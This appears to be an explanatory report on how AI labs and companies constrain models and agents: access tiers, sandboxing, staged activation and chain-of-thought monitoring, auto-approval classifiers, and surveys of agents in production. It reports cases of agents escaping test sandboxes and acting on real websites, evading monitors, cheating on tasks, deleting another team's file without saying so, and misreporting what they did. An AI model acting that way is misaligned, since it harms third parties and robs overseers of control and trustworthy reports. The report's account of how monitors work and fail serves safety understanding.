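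According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model is off for enterprise customers until an administrator enables it. Administrators can also limit it to approved websites and desktop applications, control uploads and downloads, and require a person's approval before consequential actions. These constraints apply to work on any subject, but the customer decides how strict they are.

### How far the pattern extends

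In June, Axios described frontier labs as "converging" on selective access for their models with the strongest hacking skills. Its evidence came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are too few companies to establish a trend across an industry that also includes Google, Meta and xAI. Google's position is less clear. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering in its products, and Google is helping to draft the jailbreak scale, but neither involves offering vetted customers a less restricted version of a public model.

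Anthropic and OpenAI are shifting towards constrained systems, mostly in cybersecurity and biology. On most other subjects, ordinary and vetted customers get the same answers. The main exceptions are Anthropic's limits on distillation and on building advanced AI, which protect its commercial lead as well as public safety. Anthropic has put safeguards on more of its models, but they now intervene less often on Fable. Counting only the models with classifiers would therefore overstate the shift for a typical user.

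None of these limits bind someone who runs an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so restrictions on a closed model delay wider access to its abilities. Anthropic says one purpose of Project Glasswing was to use this delay to give defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. How long defenders have depends on the task. They had already lost this lead for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, since Kimi K2.7 could find them too, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has released the weights of other Kimi models. They may still have it for the kind of attack that Astra built against a hardened browser.

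Once a downloadable model can do the same work, a classifier on Claude will inconvenience attackers but won't stop those willing to switch. It will still block honest customers who prefer Claude, so the case for each restriction weakens as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's limits on distillation are partly meant to slow that progress, because a developer who copies a restricted ability from Claude could release it in a model without safeguards.

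## How far have monitoring and isolation reached into training and testing?

Safety classifiers and access tiers apply to finished models. Before release, labs train a model on tasks that involve running code and test how well it can hack. They have to switch off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for the hacking tests, because otherwise the tests would partly measure the classifiers. With those safeguards off, the test environment has to keep the model away from real systems.

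This barrier failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also compromised four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The agents had been working together for months, apparently without OpenAI's staff noticing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close tracking of agents' logs a basic part of monitoring. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only on the highest-risk work.

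OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes the same claim about failures in Anthropic's testing. If both companies are right, their customers' agents ran under tighter limits than the agents in their own tests.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

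According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused every run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This kind of training carries some of the same risk as a hacking test, because the model tries actions with working tools before anyone knows how it will behave. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, after adding new safety and security requirements. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Other research and product work continued.

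Astra had played no part in the incident, but it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That gave OpenAI a second reason for caution, because its own rules required stronger safeguards before developing such a model further.

The new rules require stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes and for other software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI has also added network controls, so that a breach of one workload or service should not give access to the internet or another internal network. It has removed some shared services, reduced standing privileges, and is building automated attacks to test the remaining boundaries. The strictest version applies to all work with Astra and to all cybersecurity work. In August, many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first.

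A second barrier helps a great deal, but labs run so many tests that even rare failures will happen. If each barrier had a 1% chance of failing in a given run, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one run in 10,000. Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face incident covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and at that rate both barriers would have failed in about 14 of them. The true risk could be higher, because one wrong setting can disable several protections at once. So labs also need a way to detect when isolation has failed.

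### Monitoring in stages

OpenAI's new monitoring begins with activation classifiers, small detectors that read a model's internal activity on every token it produces. When a classifier flags something suspicious, automated investigators use more computation to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

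OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of a breach, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The two periods together can last an hour, which may be too long. In one incident Anthropic found, Claude published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI's isolation should keep an agent from doing the same, but the monitoring matters most when isolation has failed.

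Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier for evaluations that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the harness runs the tool call, then ends the task and alerts a person. Because it assesses each action before the result is available, it may block harmless work more often or miss a plan whose separate steps look innocent.

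Monitoring is harder in training than in a product because the weights are still changing. If the model gets no reward when a monitor stops an attempt, an attempt that breaks the same rule undetected scores better, so reinforcement learning may teach the model to evade detection. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of earlier runs, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

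Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports his reasons, which are that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning and that models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Classifiers that read internal activity and checks on tool use don't need the written reasoning, but without it investigators would find it harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate breach.

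### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. At 20%, a lab with a fixed amount of compute can do about 17% less work with monitoring than without it (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83).

Monitoring increases the compute used by a whole training run by less than 20%. In reinforcement learning, some compute is used for inference, to generate the model's attempts, and some to update the weights. If the attempts use 60 of a run's 100 units, monitoring adds 20% of that, or 12 units. The increase across the company is probably smaller still, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors.

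Working in stages costs less because the expensive checks run only on what the cheap ones select. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar two-stage search of the company's old transcripts. A first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. But the second stage can't catch what the first one misses. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs with internet access, and one of those runs contained a fourth incident.

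OpenAI's monitoring used to focus on frontier training runs and the agents its staff used. It now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all internal use of Astra with tools. That is a lot of work to check, since by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to its customers, which is one reason their long tasks can end early. This monitoring resembles what OpenAI uses for internal deployments, so in this case a constraint spread from a lab's own work to its products. The 20% estimate and OpenAI's promise not to pass the cost on to customers both concerned research, and the estimate may not hold for customers' use.

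### Anthropic's tests and the open web

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On July 23 it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. It eventually identified four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

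The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and in nine of 43 test runs the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

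Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments needed human review and others needed a better classifier. Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Their tests should have no internet access by default. Before each test, they should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, and a monitor should be able to end the run during the test.

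On October 9 Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, this time on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server with a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

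*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. The article also reports that police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide.

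Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September. It had expanded monitoring of its internal agents in August, but mostly with reviews of finished work. Such reviews can find an unwanted form after Claude has sent it, but can't stop Claude from sending it.

Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about which forms a model may submit, but it makes some tests less realistic because an agent that researches questions online will have to work with saved pages or a simulation. The ban also doesn't address the incidents that happened during internal use.

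Google DeepMind also has a voluntary safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, but having a policy doesn't show whether a company isolates and monitors its training runs. The evidence for this change therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and may not apply to the rest of the industry.

### Outside checks on the companies' accounts

Outsiders have confirmed some of the events. The State Department and the Philadelphia police gave their own accounts, and the AI Security Institute itself reported the incident in its tests. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

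OpenAI is the only source for the length of its training pause, the reach of its monitoring, the 20% overhead and the 30-minute rule. It has said what it expects staff to do under that rule, but not how often they meet the deadline. Anthropic is likewise the only source for its training pause and for how well its new classifier works. When OpenAI announced its safeguards in August, Forlini found it difficult to say whether they were adequate because the company had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident.

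Both companies have brought in outside reviewers. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, is helping OpenAI review the incident, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, are assessing how the models behaved. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks of access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. These reviews mainly concern what went wrong. An audit of the new safeguards would have to check whether they cover the runs the companies say they do, and whether anyone responds in time.

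Gaps in the companies' own disclosures are a good reason to want such an audit. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was incomplete, though the company corrected it itself. In July it described the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. By the end of August it had also identified two alignment problems, and in September it added the fourth incident. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose a separate incident in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

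The US government now requires AI companies to report such incidents and repair the damage. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The administration has not said what penalties a company would face for failing to report. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice, and Anthropic did not find the visa applications until weeks or months after Claude had sent them.

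### Lasting change or temporary reaction

The pauses were meant to be temporary, and most have ended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both labs slowed or paused some work but neither is stopping. Whether the change lasts depends on the isolation and monitoring the labs put in place before restarting.

Some of this work started before the incidents, which suggests it was not only a reaction to bad publicity. In April Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its post named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. OpenAI's monitoring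 rule applies to any model above a certain level of capability, so it will cover future models above that level unless OpenAI changes it.

But labs have withdrawn safety commitments before. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. A lab could use the same argument against spending 20% more on monitored work than its rivals do. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

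The isolation seems most likely to last, because most of its cost is engineering that the labs have paid for or begun, and removing it would save little. The ban on live web access will probably loosen, because some tests need the web. Anthropic already says it will consider exceptions for outside testers if it can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the scope of the test.

Monitoring is more vulnerable to competition because the lab pays for it on every run. A lab could also weaken it without anyone outside noticing, by making the first classifiers less sensitive or leaving more workloads unmonitored. But Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on AI progress. If he is right, a lab that cut monitoring to save compute might have to run its most capable agents less, which could slow its research.

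## Can restrictions around a model replace training it to behave well?

Developers can train a model to act as they and its users intend, which researchers call alignment, or they can put limits around it that apply however it behaves. If the limits were good enough, labs could safely release very capable models with little concern for alignment. That is already possible for some narrow uses, but much less so for agents that run code and browse the web.

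### Misuse that a model can't recognise

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how a model will be used. Their main example was phishing, in which an attacker's email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a page to visit. The harmful content is on the page, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

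They said the same of biological weapons, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist could use even a perfectly truthful model by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses already protect against phishing this way. They also argued that misuse is easier to detect by looking back over an account's hundreds of requests than by judging each request as it arrives.

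The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. Suspending the account after ten attempts would reduce this to about 13%. Real attempts aren't independent, but better refusals and account suspensions clearly work well together.

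The essay was mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. They also wanted models to refuse requests for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Given those exceptions, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

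Agents have also weakened one premise of the argument, because an agent with access to a user's files and browser may see the fake web page as well as the email, and could then recognise the attack. But an attacker can still give the agent only the harmless part of the task.

### From two possible outputs to a shell

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, takes the argument for restrictions around a model furthest. Its example is a hypothetical application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The application can't do anything else, however capable the model inside it is and whatever that model computes. The model still has to identify hot dogs correctly, but the restriction removes any need to train it not to attack other computers.

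Restrictions work when a model has a fixed set of possible outputs, because the designer can list them all and check that none is dangerous. Nobody can do that for an agent with a shell, which can run almost any command the operating system allows. Customers pay for such agents because the agents can find solutions their designers didn't plan, and the same ability may let an agent find a gap in its restrictions.

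The Hugging Face breach was one example. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also found models escaping sandboxes in internal tests. It adds that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show which model was more likely to misbehave, because they also depend on how many times each model ran.

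Simple limits can still prevent a lot of bad behaviour. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang describes telling five frontier models to cheat and applying one fixed rule to their tool calls, which reduced successful cheating by about 79%. The remaining fifth would be far too much if each success could cause serious damage. The result was published on a company blog, in a post whose title includes the claim that security "has to be enforced outside the model".

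When OpenAI announced the monitoring for Astra, it wrote that these safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". It aims to make future models so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards.

### Same test, different model

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests the model didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, a 79% reduction that OpenAI credits to new training techniques. Dang's rule happened to have an effect of the same size on a different kind of behaviour.

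Another test used decoys based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI's agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. The model could try to solve its assigned task or attack the security infrastructure around it. Without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately.

A model that attacks no decoys in a test may still attack them occasionally. A model that attacked decoys 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of attacking none in 100 tests. A rate that low would still matter to a lab that runs hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

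OpenAI also tested what models do after an automatic reviewer rejects one of their actions. A model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar action or tries to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer, which suggests that training can make restrictions around a model more effective.

OpenAI designed these tests itself, partly around a failure it had just tried to fix. Gray Swan offers outside evidence on the related problem of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

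The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
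| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom is too large to be due to chance, though the small differences near the top could be. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The models differ in size and ability as well as in alignment training, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from training. Still, choosing a different model can greatly change how often an agent attempts something that the restrictions around it must stop.

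Cheating isn't peculiar to Gray Swan's scenarios. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found it in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

InternetUA also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. This is especially concerning because training is the main protection a developer can supply with such a model.

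### Same model, different system

The system around a model can also greatly affect safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligning AI Teams* when they gave Claude models the same jobs alone and in teams. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient.

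No program could meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and missing fewer patients. Teams of one manager and eight programmers missed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

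Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models.

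The results varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. All five were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

This is good evidence for careful system design, but a safety lead is not a constraint, because it doesn't block anything. It is another copy of the same model, instructed to take responsibility for the whole program, and the arrangement works because the model acts on those instructions. A model that had not learned to care about missed patients would probably make a poor safety lead.

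Blocking an AI agent's bad work may not stop its teammates from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Designers may therefore need to hide rejected work from the other agents.

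*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models handling requests in a simulated bank. In one of the five harnesses, a second copy of the model acted as a reviewer that could block any message or any action that changed a customer's account. Adding the reviewer to an otherwise identical harness reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases. The agents did not refuse more legitimate requests, but the harness used about 1.8 times as many input tokens with the reviewer as without it.

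Review may have helped here because the bank's written rules applied to individual actions, whereas the danger in the sepsis program came from how its parts worked together. But the reviewer shared the agent's weaknesses. Customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. They handled 67% of these cases correctly with or without the reviewer. A few lines of ordinary code could count the days perfectly, so a fixed rule would work better here than either the agent or its reviewer.

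Huyut also found that in 26% of violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. A monitor that read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so it would have to read the action log to catch these cases.

A harness can also undo some of the effect of a model's training. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, to GPT models alone and in five harnesses built for scientific work. GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests when used alone and to 72% in a harness called DrugAgent, with the same weights.

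When the request was direct, the increase in DrugAgent was 46 points with GPT-5.5, 18 with GPT-5.6-Luna and zero with GPT-6-Luna, so newer models kept more of their caution. Persistent attackers still succeeded more often against GPT-6-Luna in a harness, at rates between 8% and 30% depending on the harness, compared with 2% against the model alone. A company that adds a harness to make a model more useful should therefore test the model's refusals again.

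A harness's effect on safety can be small on average but large for a particular model and test. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores across 60,112 evaluations, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But one harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on a test of whether models simply agree with the user.

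Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which weakens the evidence for both training and system design.

### How the two combine

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in a fraction *a* of its tasks, and the restrictions around it stop a fraction *b* of those attempts. Harm then occurs in a fraction

*a*(1 − *b*)

of tasks. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 90%, this is one task in 1,000. Better training that reduced *a* to 0.1% would lower it to one in 10,000, and so would better restrictions that raised *b* to 99%. In this calculation, a developer could simply choose whichever was cheaper.

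The calculation treats *a* and *b* as independent, but *b* depends partly on the model. A capable model that works against a restriction is more likely to get past it than one that accepts a refusal and looks for a safer approach. Alignment training can therefore reduce the number of harmful attempts and help restrictions stop the rest. Restrictions, in turn, limit the damage when training fails.

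Restrictions can replace alignment where a designer can list the safe outputs or write the rule in code, as with the hot-dog application and the 14-day limit. They are also the better defence against misuse that looks harmless to the model. For an agent with broad access and a loosely defined job, restrictions and alignment complement each other, and having one doesn't justify neglecting the other.

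In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), although the company had already built stronger isolation and monitoring for the previous Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe.

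Tighter permissions could have kept the model away from some of those tools but could not have made its reports honest. A user who has to check everything an agent says it did loses much of the benefit of using one. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell such an agent, so the decision was not purely about safety. Still, OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks, instead of trying to sell it with tighter restrictions.

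With the first Astra, too, OpenAI combined isolation and monitoring with an alignment test, which the model had to pass before staff could use it internally.

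## How constrained are the agents that companies run?

Companies that deploy agents rarely train the models inside them, so they control the agents mainly through the software around the models. They can keep runs short, let agents read important systems but not change them, or require a person to approve the agents' actions. Most of the deployed agents that researchers surveyed in 2025 had tight limits of this kind. In 2026, many programmers began letting software approve actions they used to approve themselves.

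### Agents in production in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of how companies build and control agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. They recruited the teams through professional contacts and talks at technical events. They also ran an online survey, advertised at a Berkeley summit on agents, an industry meetup, an online course and on social media. It drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the percentages cover small groups that vary by question.

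| Finding | Share | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 deployed agents in the survey |
| The team uses models without further training | 70% | 14 of the 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 deployed agents in the survey |
| Another model checks the output | 52% | The same 31 agents |
| The agent follows a workflow set in advance | 80% | 16 of the 20 interviewed teams |

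According to the abstract, 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that most teams use human evaluation. Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 points for the 68% figure and about 15 for the 74%. These samples weren't random, and people who attend summits on agents probably work at companies that are ahead of the average.

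The data are also old for this field. Pan and colleagues collected them between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

The interviews describe these limits in more detail. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in online services and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams run agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. Another agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox where automated tests check the result.

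Prototypes and research systems in the full survey tended to run for more steps than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately reduce autonomy before release. But the survey didn't follow any agent over time, so agents that already had tight limits may instead have been more likely to be released.

The study also concludes that companies make agents reliable through system design rather than changes to the model. Zaharia, who helped lead the study, made a similar case for compound AI systems with colleagues in 2024. The interviews support this conclusion for companies that buy their models. Teams avoided further training because it takes a lot of work and they might have to repeat it with each new model. But this is weak evidence about where the gains come from overall, since 17 of the 20 teams relied on closed models that other companies had trained, and most chose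 the strongest they could get.

### Why companies limit their agents

Reliability is the main reason companies give for constraining their agents. 11 of 29 survey respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge. Short runs help because even a small error rate per step adds up over a long task.

Frequent checks matter most when mistakes take a long time to discover. A coding agent can run tests within seconds, but the insurance agent's developers may learn of an error only when a patient's treatment is delayed or someone loses money.

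Liability ranked much lower in the survey. Five of the 29 respondents put compliance and user trust first, and only one chose the category that covers who is responsible for an agent's decisions. The respondents were mostly engineers, though, and a company's lawyers might have answered differently. A team whose agent only makes suggestions to an employee has also avoided much of the liability problem.

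Legal duties were more prominent in *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a smaller study based on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies. Seven companies used AI mainly as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. None let agents build or maintain whole programs alone. One company in a safety-regulated business required two people to evaluate code. The study also describes a safety-regulated company that had built an experimental group of agents to assess risks, but safety work required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the agents were too unpredictable to meet that requirement.

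Confidentiality can limit which model a company uses as well as what the model may do. Some of these companies could not send their data outside the company, so they ran smaller models on their own computers and accepted weaker performance.

The cost of running the model was a minor concern for most of the teams Pan and colleagues studied, because it was small compared with the pay of the nurses, engineers and other experts whose time the agents saved. But an expert who has to approve every step saves little time, so companies have a reason to loosen the limits once they trust the agent.

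Labs' release safeguards are mostly meant to stop customers from misusing a model to harm other people, whereas a company usually trusts the employees who use its agents and worries more about the agent's own mistakes, which it may have to pay for. As models become more capable, labs may therefore have more reason to restrict access, even as greater reliability gives companies less reason to check each step. A regulator may still require a human check after the agent has become more accurate than the person checking it.

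### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Records of how people use agents are better evidence of change than surveys, but the companies that sell the agents hold most of those records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, it measured how long the agent worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user.

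The median run length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 before falling back somewhat. So a few people were giving Claude much longer jobs.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already work with more autonomy than users gave them. Many new users joined over the same period, which makes any trend in the average user's behaviour hard to see.

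People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

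Among other companies' agents that use Claude through the API, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was 67% for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. Claude made these classifications from single tool calls, so it could have missed a reviewer who checked the work later. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the results are weaker evidence about agents in other jobs.

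### Software that approves for people

Until 2026, programmers who used coding agents mostly had to either approve many actions by hand or turn the checks off. Several vendors now also let a classifier or a second agent decide whether to approve an action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one version in detail. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. A classifier examines most other actions, such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check re-examines what the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

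In Anthropic's early tests, adding the second check reduced the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples from real use, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

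OpenAI's version for Codex uses a second agent to review requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same, and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four rejections and asked the user about the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

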